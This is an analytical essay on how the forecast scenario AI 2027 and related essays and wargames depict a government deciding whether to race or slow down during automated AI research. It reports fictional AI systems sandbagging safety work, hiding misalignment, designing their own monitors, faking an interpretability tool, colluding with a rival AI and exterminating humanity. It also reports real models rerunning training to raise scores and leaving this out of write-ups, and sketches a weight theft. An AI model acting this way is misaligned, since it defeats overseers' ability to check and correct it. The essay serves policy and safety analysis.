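# How AI scenarios and wargames depict a government's choice during an intelligence explosion

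## Automated AI research and the choice it gives a government

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the coding, experiments and planning needed to build better AI systems. The leading AI companies already use their own models for a good part of this work. If that share keeps growing, officials may learn that a company in their country has AI systems improving AI faster than people can, perhaps with a rival state a few months behind. A small number of scenarios, essays and games depict that moment and how officials might then choose to race ahead, slow down or stop. The works differ in how much the officials know, how late they find out, and whether an author or a player makes the decision.

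### The feedback loop

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), following a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of making one into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing the research, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. If an AI system takes over the building and the running, the company gets through more experiments in a month. Some of them turn up better training methods, which make the next model more capable. The company then uses that model in the next round of research, where it can also take on some of the analysis and design. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this cycle repeats, with each generation of AI speeding up the research behind the next.

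AI companies more often speak of recursive self-improvement, by which they mean the far end of the process, when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that this point had not been reached and was not inevitable. The company takes the process seriously anyway because AI systems have become good at the work that makes up most research, which is scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. So even an AI that never learned to pick worthwhile problems would let each researcher direct far more work than before.

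The research multiplier is how many times faster AI methods improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the multiplier at 4 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. Progress that would take human researchers alone a year would take three months at a multiplier of 4, about two weeks at 25 and an afternoon at 2,000. These multipliers are forecasts, and nobody has measured anything close to the higher ones.

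The multiplier covers only methods, but AI also improves because companies buy more chips. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, estimates in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that better methods account for about half of AI progress since 2020. By his arithmetic, if methods improved ten times faster and the stock of chips stayed fixed, AI as a whole would improve about five times faster.

Staff productivity is a separate measure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, a figure the company thinks is somewhat high. Anthropic also estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety group Redwood Research, disputes this estimate and offers a guess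 that research labour moving about five times faster would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, an official can infer little from a company's claim about staff productivity about how soon its next model will arrive.

Those who expect an intelligence explosion point to the supply of research labour. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows much faster. Each year, running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times more efficient, and the computing power available for running models grows about two and a half times. Together, these trends allow about 25 times as many AI workers each year. If they held until AI research effort matched the human total, the combined effort would then grow at roughly the AI rate.

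But many sceptics expect compute, the supply of computing power, to slow the loop, since a thousand extra AI researchers sharing the same chips may mostly wait their turn to run experiments. Alexander and his co-authors reply that cleverer researchers get more out of the chips they have. The sceptics answer that finding more efficient methods also takes experiments, so chips still limit progress. Alexander concedes that this is partly right, but holds that smaller gains remain, such as the same researchers thinking faster, and that these compound. He also cites a survey in which most AI researchers said that many AI helpers and no extra compute would make their work go somewhat faster. That is weak support for the scenario's forecast of superintelligence in a year or so.

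Human review, like limited compute, can slow automated AI research. At Anthropic, review of code has become a bottleneck now that AI writes most of it. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go.

### How much the laboratories automate now

By late 2026, AI did much of the routine research work at the leading laboratories, while people still chose the direction. In its second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole rise. The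 Rundown AI also reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past on benchmarks of well-specified tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI help probably explained most of the acceleration. This estimate is only a rough measure of how much AI speeds up research, because benchmark scores also rise with compute and METR ran no controlled experiment.

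Whole research projects remain harder for AI models. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. The better model achieved 15% of the paper's gains after the testers adjusted for its slower training. Newer models also fell short, even though their training data probably included the paper. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

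### Misalignment, weights and lead

The speed of automated research is more worrying because developers cannot be sure what goals their systems have. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than specifying them directly, and nobody yet has a reliable way to identify the goals that result. Automated research makes this problem harder because a possibly misaligned system may also be doing the research, including research on its own safety. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment of present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

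The Epoch AI test gives a small example of why an AI's account of its own work needs checking. Both models made little headway and repeated near-identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores. Anthropic's Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. The other model left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating or confusion. An official reading an AI-written assurance about the next model would face the same uncertainty, with far more at stake.

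A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a file. Training takes a huge amount of compute but copying the file takes almost none, so anyone who steals it has the model, though they still need chips to run it. AI 2027 judged that no American project was on track to protect its weights from a determined state by 2027.

Theft matters so much because it wipes out a project's lead over its nearest rival. People usually measure a lead in months, but each month brings more progress once the loop is running. At a multiplier of 50, three months hold more than twelve years of progress in methods at the human pace. A lead also gives a government time to be cautious. With a six-month lead, it can in principle halt for five months and still be ahead. If a rival has just copied the weights, even a week's delay may look reckless.

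### The decision point

The decision point is the moment when officials who know of automated AI research must choose to continue, accelerate, slow down or stop. Racing means continuing or accelerating to stay ahead of a rival. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development, and a pause stops it completely but temporarily. Officials have several methods for racing and several for slowing or pausing, and can combine them.

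Governments can do nothing, which leaves the decision to the company. They can add security by vetting staff, hardening data centres and guarding the model weights. This protects the lead and probably slows development little, so people who disagree about racing can still agree on it, but it does not make a misaligned model any safer. Governments can also take control of companies, through measures ranging from contract terms to nationalisation. Alexander does not expect full nationalisation, and in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* he predicts that once AI becomes expert at hacking, governments will treat AI companies somewhat as they treat uranium miners.

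Sabotage of a rival could range from a cyberattack to missile strikes on data centres. Alexander explains its appeal by analogy with the early nuclear age. A state that expects its enemy to get a decisive weapon next year can give in or try something desperate beforehand, and the state that gets the weapon first has a reason to use it before the other catches up. If superintelligence is as decisive, a state three months behind might be tempted to strike. The gap might also lead both sides to negotiate, since each would have reason to fear the other's next move.

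A government could immediately order a unilateral slowdown. The objection is that its rival would carry on. Anthropic makes a similar argument about companies, saying that a pause by a single laboratory would change who the front-runner is and accomplish little else. Ordering a slowdown on one project can also free chips for others, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it placed tighter security restrictions on one model, Astra. Over the following week, the chip time used by Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the lost time. A government that slows one project would need to decide what happens to the idle chips.

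A treaty would address the worry about rivals if each side could verify the other's compliance. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and a party that cheated could take the lead. The parties would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, but an intelligence explosion might allow only a year. Even so, Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown.

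### Scenarios, essays and tabletop exercises

No government has yet faced this choice as the scenarios depict it, with AI systems running most AI research and a rival close behind, so anyone studying it has to rely largely on arguments and invented cases.

A forecast scenario is a dated story of how events might unfold, which its authors support with estimates. AI 2027, for example, comes with separate forecasts of compute, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security. Its authors also write the choice, and the story splits into one version with a race and another with a slowdown. Readers learn in some detail what the authors think would follow from each decision, but much less about which one a real president would make.

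Some essays argue for a particular choice, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for preparing to make one. It imagines the century from 1925 happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Advanced AI could speed up technology in this way while officials still think, sleep and hold meetings at the old pace. The essay concludes that some work has to be done beforehand: rules against extreme concentrations of power, AI tools that help people make decisions, and enough general understanding that officials need less time to catch up. Such essays can show what officials ought to do, or what would help them, without predicting that they will do it.

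A tabletop exercise, also called a wargame, is a discussion game in which people play officials, companies or states through an invented crisis. The players make the choices and may well surprise the designers, but the designers set the conditions, such as how fast AI improves, how long the lead is, whether the AI is misaligned and how much of the evidence the players see. A designer who gives the American team a two-month lead and a recently stolen model makes racing more attractive before the game starts.

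## AI 2027: how the fictional White House learns of automated research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from its first clumsy AI agents in mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. In the story, the American government learns of automated AI research months before the public does, but does not grasp what it means until August 2027. By then it has spent half a year treating AI as a contest with China.

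### The authors, their method and the cast

AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025 and has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, he foresaw American controls on chip exports to China and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, worked on the chip and security forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a readable story.

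Work on *AI 2027* began in January 2024. For each period, the team asked what would happen next, wrote it down and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again, repeating this many times. The process produced the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The text drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast from the month the scenario was released, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) say that there had been about 30 exercises by then and that people who had worked in government sometimes played the American side. Lifland also says that many of the commenters had technical backgrounds. Experts therefore probably checked the account of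 AI research more closely than the account of Washington.

The scenario's dates are less firm than its month-by-month format suggests. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the project, suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. In November 2026, however, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), published on the military news site Defense One, still cited experts as saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

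Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that the forecast did not seem to be based on scientific evidence. Kokotajlo replied that the team's reasoning was on its website and invited critics to write rival scenarios. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that is far more pessimistic about building superintelligence, praised the forecast's emphasis on recursive self-improvement.

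OpenBrain stands for whichever American company is in the lead, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, trails by about six months in mid-2026, largely because China has only 12% of the world's computing power for AI. The Chinese leadership responds by starting to merge the country's AI research into a single effort around DeepCent and by moving chips and researchers to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. OpenBrain's model Agent-1 gives a research multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. Its successor, Agent-2, still in training in January 2027, gives a multiplier of 3.

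### January and February: fifty officials and a briefing

OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, citing the model's dangers, but it also wants to keep the model working on the company's own research. Apart from Chinese spies, about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do. Two hundred work for OpenBrain and 50 for the government: 15 at the White House, ten each at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five at the US AI Safety Institute, which evaluates advanced models. None are from Congress, the courts or an allied country. Of the 200 at OpenBrain, 140 work on making the models more capable and ten on preventing misalignment, so an official with a question is far more likely to end up talking to someone who works on capabilities.

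This small group already has reason to worry, because OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The tests don't show whether it would try.

In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the Safety Institute. It tells them because only the executive branch can stop it, since Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little, and because a President who found out some other way might be furious. A friendly President can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors. Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed the company's motives more bluntly with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo expects the company to frighten the President deliberately with demonstrations, then use his alarm to lobby for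 going faster. Alexander added that AI may become so unpopular that the company needs the President to fend off hostile laws, and that it can win him over by playing up national security.

The officials react much as OpenBrain would want, and they care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and the Department of Defense considers this a critical advantage. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, where first place always goes to the current crisis. The skill that officials now treat as a weapon is much the same one that worried the safety team a month earlier, since a model that can break into an enemy's servers can also break into servers to hide in.

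Somebody mentions nationalising OpenBrain, and a staffer writes the President a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalisation. The two extremes differ in who controls the company, and the memo does not raise the question of how fast it should go. The President listens to his advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalisation would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. He only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense. At its first decision point, the government chooses to continue and treats the matter as one of contract terms.

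In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander calls this interest in hacking bad news for people who want a pause, because officials who picture AI as an army of automated hackers will not want to let China's get ahead.

### The theft of Agent-2

Chinese intelligence has wanted OpenBrain's weights since mid-2026. Its hackers and spies think they can steal them, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. When the Chinese leadership recognises how important Agent-2 is, it orders them to steal it.

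OpenBrain is not ready for an attack by a state. It is at the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, which is enough against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The fourth level would stop a routine operation by a capable state, and the fifth would stop a top-priority one. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates that a company would need about 12 months to get from the third level to the fifth, even if the government made it a top priority. He also cites a poll at an AI security workshop in November 2024, where 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. The sample is small and people who attend such workshops may worry more than most, but the result suggests that the theft in the story is plausible.

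The online edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes in detail how thieves steal Agent-2. They use the credentials of an insider, who may be friendly, coerced or unaware. They copy the model in fragments from about 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic, and finish in under two hours. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places.

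Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 monitoring OpenBrain's network flags an unusual transfer. It alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The signs point unmistakably to theft by a state.

The American government might easily have missed the theft. Dean reports that ten participants in a security workshop put the chance of it discovering such a theft within a month at 47%. He raised the figure a little for the scenario because he thought officials would be watching more closely. If nobody had noticed, China would have gained just as much, but the theft would not have prompted the White House to act.

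The White House now tightens its control over OpenBrain and adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The simplest robust defence would be to close every fast connection out of the data centres, but this would slow progress because the centres that train the model have to exchange weights quickly. OpenBrain keeps the connections open and adds monitoring and encryption. The need for speed limits how much security the government can get, even in the days after a major theft.

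The President retaliates by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent. By this time China has 40% of its AI computing power in the guarded zone, where it has cut outside connections and divided the work into compartments, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Dean's forecast helps explain why. He measures an AI system's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a top team of five people would need. In April 2027 the figure is 24 hours for OpenBrain's best model and ten for DeepCent's, a 2.4-fold advantage. The workshop participants thought the Americans would need roughly a 10- to 50-fold advantage to slow DeepCent by a third. Dean therefore estimates that sabotage reduces DeepCent's research multiplier by only 3% in April and 10% in August, but by 40% in December, when OpenBrain's advantage is 50-fold.

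Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, and DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running.

All of this pushes the White House toward racing. OpenBrain loses most of its six-month lead in a single morning, and with it the room for a pause. Officials who had talked of an arms race now have proof that China is racing too. Because the cyberattacks fail, they also lose the easiest way to slow DeepCent down, which makes trying to outrun it look more attractive. The new security arrangements bind the company and the government more closely, so a delay at OpenBrain begins to look like a setback for the country.

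After the theft, the fictional officials do not consider waiting to train better models until OpenBrain's defences are good enough, which Dean estimates would take until about the end of 2027. Waiting might have been wise, because if OpenBrain cannot protect its weights, each better model it trains would give China something better to steal. By May the officials are satisfied that the weights are safe for now, after OpenBrain has closed enough connections that a similar theft would take more than three months. A larger Chinese operation could still succeed, although American intelligence is confident it would see one coming.

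### March to July: few people know

Agent-3 arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, but the research multiplier rises only to 4.

In April the safety team tries to make sure Agent-3 has the right goals. The model sometimes flatters users and covers up failures, and before honesty training it even invents data. These incidents become rarer with training, but the team cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. The general view at OpenBrain is that the methods seem to work and that critics should prove otherwise. Nobody in the story tells the White House about the safety team's doubts that spring.

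By May, the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 at a briefing. They agree that artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across the board, is probably imminent, but they disagree about the implications. People in government are talking about "superintelligence", but most still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because few have seen the newest models and partly because the idea sounds like science fiction. Officials therefore continue with something they understand, security against Chinese espionage. Anyone working on OpenBrain's models must now get a security clearance within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some who sympathise with AI safety. It fears that the last group might become whistleblowers, and their removal means losing some of the employees most likely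 to warn officials about misalignment. One spy remains and keeps sending research secrets to Beijing.

America's allies know even less. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as release outside the company. Agent-3 works only inside OpenBrain, so the British government doesn't learn of it. Any real agreement with the same wording would leave out the models that matter most in an intelligence explosion, since the company has good reasons to use them only internally.

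By June the multiplier is 10 and most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. In July rival American companies, which have only now built something close to OpenBrain's automated coder from January, call for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. This is the first push for a slowdown in the story, and the rivals would profit from one. They are too late, because OpenBrain has the President's support.

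OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and publicly releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the model a week before the release. One of them retrains it on published data about biological weapons, and it seems alarmingly good at guiding amateurs in making such weapons. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But the model resists misuse while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, so this finding too can be used to argue for guarding the weights without slowing development. Among Americans, 25% approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove.

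### August: the contingency plans

In August OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 25, and White House officials realise that AI systems now dominate the research. At a multiplier of 2 or 3, they could still think of AI as good assistants. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the mood among informed officials to the worst part of the Cold War. Defence officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless.

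The President also wonders whether the AIs are flattering him and will later betray him, as people have done to him and to most politicians. He can only ask OpenBrain, which assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient, although four months earlier its safety team could not say whether Agent-3 was honest.

The White House carries on because its officials believe they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. They try to calm the public with job training and unemployment insurance, and they tighten restrictions on chip exports. They also wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They give their closest intelligence partners, the Five Eyes countries, limited access to Agent-3 to build goodwill in case of a conflict.

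White House officials also draw up contingency plans, the boldest of which are for a threat to the American lead. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, they could take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against 10% for DeepCent. AI 2027 describes this as a legal and political nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might buy them off. The White House also asks the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese data centres as a last resort.

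A much smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue. Officials think this unlikely, and the intelligence agencies worry mainly that an escaped AI would seek refuge with one of America's adversaries. AI 2027 compares this to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied himself with its rivals and came back to destroy it. No one knows how to prevent such an alliance, so the government and OpenBrain settle for an emergency system to shut down any data centre where something suspicious happens. It works only if someone detects the problem in time, and a misaligned model would have a strong incentive to hide it.

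Diplomats consider a treaty. They ask whether the two countries could halt research together if someone found evidence of a rogue AI, and how each could check on the other. Large data centres are easy to detect and nuclear treaties offer a starting point for verification, but officials would rather extend the American lead on their own.

China has reached many of the same conclusions from a weaker position. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has half its computing power. Each month, OpenBrain makes as much progress in methods as human researchers would in about 25 months, while DeepCent makes ten months' worth, so the gap grows by about 15 months of human work. The new export restrictions will probably widen it further. Chinese doves propose stealing the weights again, possibly by getting someone into a data centre. Hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces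 more than 80% of American AI chips. A treaty would suit China, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

The multipliers help explain why the United States refuses a treaty. A deal would freeze a gap that is widening in America's favour, in return for promises that Washington is not sure it could verify. China's interest in a deal can also look like evidence that racing works, because China is falling behind. The two sides might have found it easier to bargain in the spring, when the theft had narrowed the gap, but the Americans were then trying to sabotage DeepCent.

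### What the White House cannot check

From January to August, almost everything the White House knows about OpenBrain's most advanced models comes from OpenBrain. The company gives the briefings, reports the theft and answers the President's question about obedience. After the theft, the government places its own people inside the company to stop spies, but nobody asks them to find out whether Agent-3 tells the truth. The five officials from the AI Safety Institute would be better suited to that job, but they play no visible part after February.

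Apart from the reassurance in August, OpenBrain does not have to mislead anyone to get this result. Agent-2 is a formidable hacker, and China does steal it. The company stresses the facts that win it support and presents them to people whose job is to look for foreign threats. Evidence of misalignment has no such audience, and it is also much weaker in these months. Officials know that the model was stolen and who stole it, but the mere possibility that it is lying gives them little to act on.

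A real President might not respond like this. Patel had been talking to a Washington journalist who found that none of the political leaders he spoke to were aware of even the possibility of stronger AI. Patel asked why a President who saw an AI do office work would conclude that superintelligence was coming, rather than better office software. Kokotajlo said he was uncertain. He could also imagine companies not telling the President, although they would risk a crackdown if a whistleblower did. Patel's objection weakens the August scenes more than the February ones, because a President needs only to believe that AI is a valuable weapon to add security terms or retaliate for a theft.

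Patel also suspected that a small change early in the story could lead to a very different ending, and the events up to August support this. If OpenBrain had kept quiet, if nobody had spotted the theft, or if the first demonstration had shown a model deceiving its developers, officials would have approached the subject with something other than China in mind. AI 2027 follows a plausible path at each of these points, and each path leads toward racing.

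*se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, complains that people generally read the scenario as a warning about competition with China much more than about unsafe AI. The fictional officials take the same message from events. The reply cites an interview in which Vice President JD Vance indicated that he had read the scenario. The interview doesn't show what he concluded, but it does mean that the story reached the sort of official it describes.

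Kokotajlo told Patel that he thinks it is bad for the President and the companies to be so closely aligned. He thinks the government lacks the expertise to handle AI safety and the companies lack the right incentives. He wants companies to tell the public once AI has automated their research, and Alexander favours legal protection for whistleblowers, so that officials hear from someone other than the chief executive. In the scenario, officials don't hear from anyone else until October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about the next model, Agent-4, to the New York Times.

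## AI 2027: the leaked memo, the 6–4 vote and the two endings

The memo concerns Agent-4, which OpenBrain is running by September 2027. A single copy working at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Limited compute holds the overall research speedup to about 50 times, but the company still makes roughly a year of progress every week. Its human researchers can barely follow the work. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

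### September: circumstantial evidence

Kokotajlo and colleagues tell the reader that Agent-4 is misaligned before anyone at OpenBrain can be sure. Agent-4's training consisted mostly of difficult tasks, with a small part devoted to honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 came out wanting to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward. It treats the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for its models, much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. Its work now includes designing a successor, Agent-5, which is supposed to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead.

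Some odd test results give Agent-4 away. When Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, adds random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the unaltered copies may be using some of their ability to do badly on purpose. The safety team's probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity, also suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while working on something unrelated. The team has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's training would neither fix nor reveal the misalignment.

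All of this could have an innocent explanation. AI systems often do better or worse for reasons nobody understands, and the probes raise false alarms. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models show only that the team could miss a scheming model. Sceptics inside the company add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 watches it in a secure data centre. But OpenBrain has put Agent-4 itself in charge of network security, because the company fears Chinese spies and Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker.

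The researchers argue in an internal memo that OpenBrain should shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a system that people can understand and trust, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate to risk their lead on this evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming in reality, so both endings already depend on some good luck.

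### October: the leak and the Oversight Committee

A whistleblower gives the memo on Agent-4's possible misalignment to the New York Times, which runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also reports test results on Agent-4's persuasion skills, knowledge of biological weapons and ability to do most white-collar jobs.

People were already suspicious of AI, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots feed the backlash. AI now does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, although unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the safety team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority, some because of jobs and others because of misalignment or weapons. One in five Americans names AI as the country's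 most important problem. America's allies realise that it has been showing them obsolete models. European leaders accuse America of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies reply that America is in an arms race and has to win it.

OpenBrain already knew everything in the leak about Agent-4 by September. But the company's leaders can no longer consider the memo in private, and the administration has to respond in public. Its officials were already nervous because the speed of AI progress had repeatedly surprised them over the past year. They also fear that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and that its aims may diverge from the country's. Fear of misalignment is a reason to slow AI development, but the government can respond to OpenBrain's power by controlling the company, whether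 or not development slows.

The White House first seeks control of OpenBrain by amending its contract with the company to set up the Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside company leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up the idea after intense protests from employees. It then announces that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now established oversight. Nobody has yet decided what to do about Agent-4.

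The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it any longer carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by physically attacking it, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute, and both options seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain gives Agent-4 more safety training and monitors it more closely while research continues at almost full speed.

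The compromise is attractive because it sounds like a concession to the researchers, but it does not address their complaint that OpenBrain cannot tell whether its safety training works. If Agent-4 has learned to look honest, more training of the same kind may only make it better at looking honest.

### One vote, two results

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two of the ten voters switch sides between the endings, but Kokotajlo and colleagues do not identify them or say how the officials and the company's leaders voted.

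AI 2027 gives a reason only for the slowdown, which it attributes to immense public pressure and the committee members' own fears of misalignment. Yet the backlash, the subpoenas and the fear inside the administration all come before the story splits, so both endings share them, along with the memo, the two-month lead and the chief executive's compromise. No new test result or Chinese move separates the two votes. Public pressure and fear can explain why a slowdown had a chance, and the close vote makes either ending believable, but none of this explains why the slowdown won in one ending and lost in the other.

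In September, OpenBrain's leaders keep Agent-4 running. In October, with the same evidence and the same lead, a mixed group decides under heavy public pressure, and the result could go either way. The authors evidently think that publicity and a wider group of decision-makers can make a slowdown possible, even when the technical case for it has not improved. This is a political judgement, and the story offers no separate evidence for it.

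### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain revises the Spec, retrains Agent-4 a little and sees the warning signs disappear. Its leaders are easily persuaded that they have dealt with the risk, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before and has become more careful. It goes on designing Agent-5 and gives it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Only about ten human safety specialists inside the project are in a position to object. When people ask Agent-4 about its research, it pretends the work is too complicated for them.

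By November Agent-5 is running. The Oversight Committee can still stop it, but Agent-5 largely designed the monitoring system the members depend on, and it ensures that they never see evidence that would make them halt the project. It also produces a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case and then wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The members are easily convinced because they have already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. The committee was supposed to give the government a check on OpenBrain, but Agent-5 can influence everything its members learn about Agent-5.

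That month China asks for a mutual slowdown. DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with their own arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them, and the race continues.

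In October, the main argument against slowing down is that China is too close. By November, China is further behind and willing to stop, and OpenBrain argues that stopping would waste a winning position. A government that accepts both arguments will not slow down, however large its lead. The November choice is probably the clearest decision point in the race ending, because the President has an offer from China and the objection that a rival would carry on alone is weaker. He would still need to verify that China had stopped, but he does not try to find out whether he could.

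Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. By then the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders have access to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AI systems direct the construction of factories. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month.

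In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms build-up and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The American and Chinese AIs propose this arrangement, which is a bargain between them at the expense of people. By mid-2030 Consensus-1 needs the land that humans occupy. It releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones kill most of the survivors.

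### The slowdown ending

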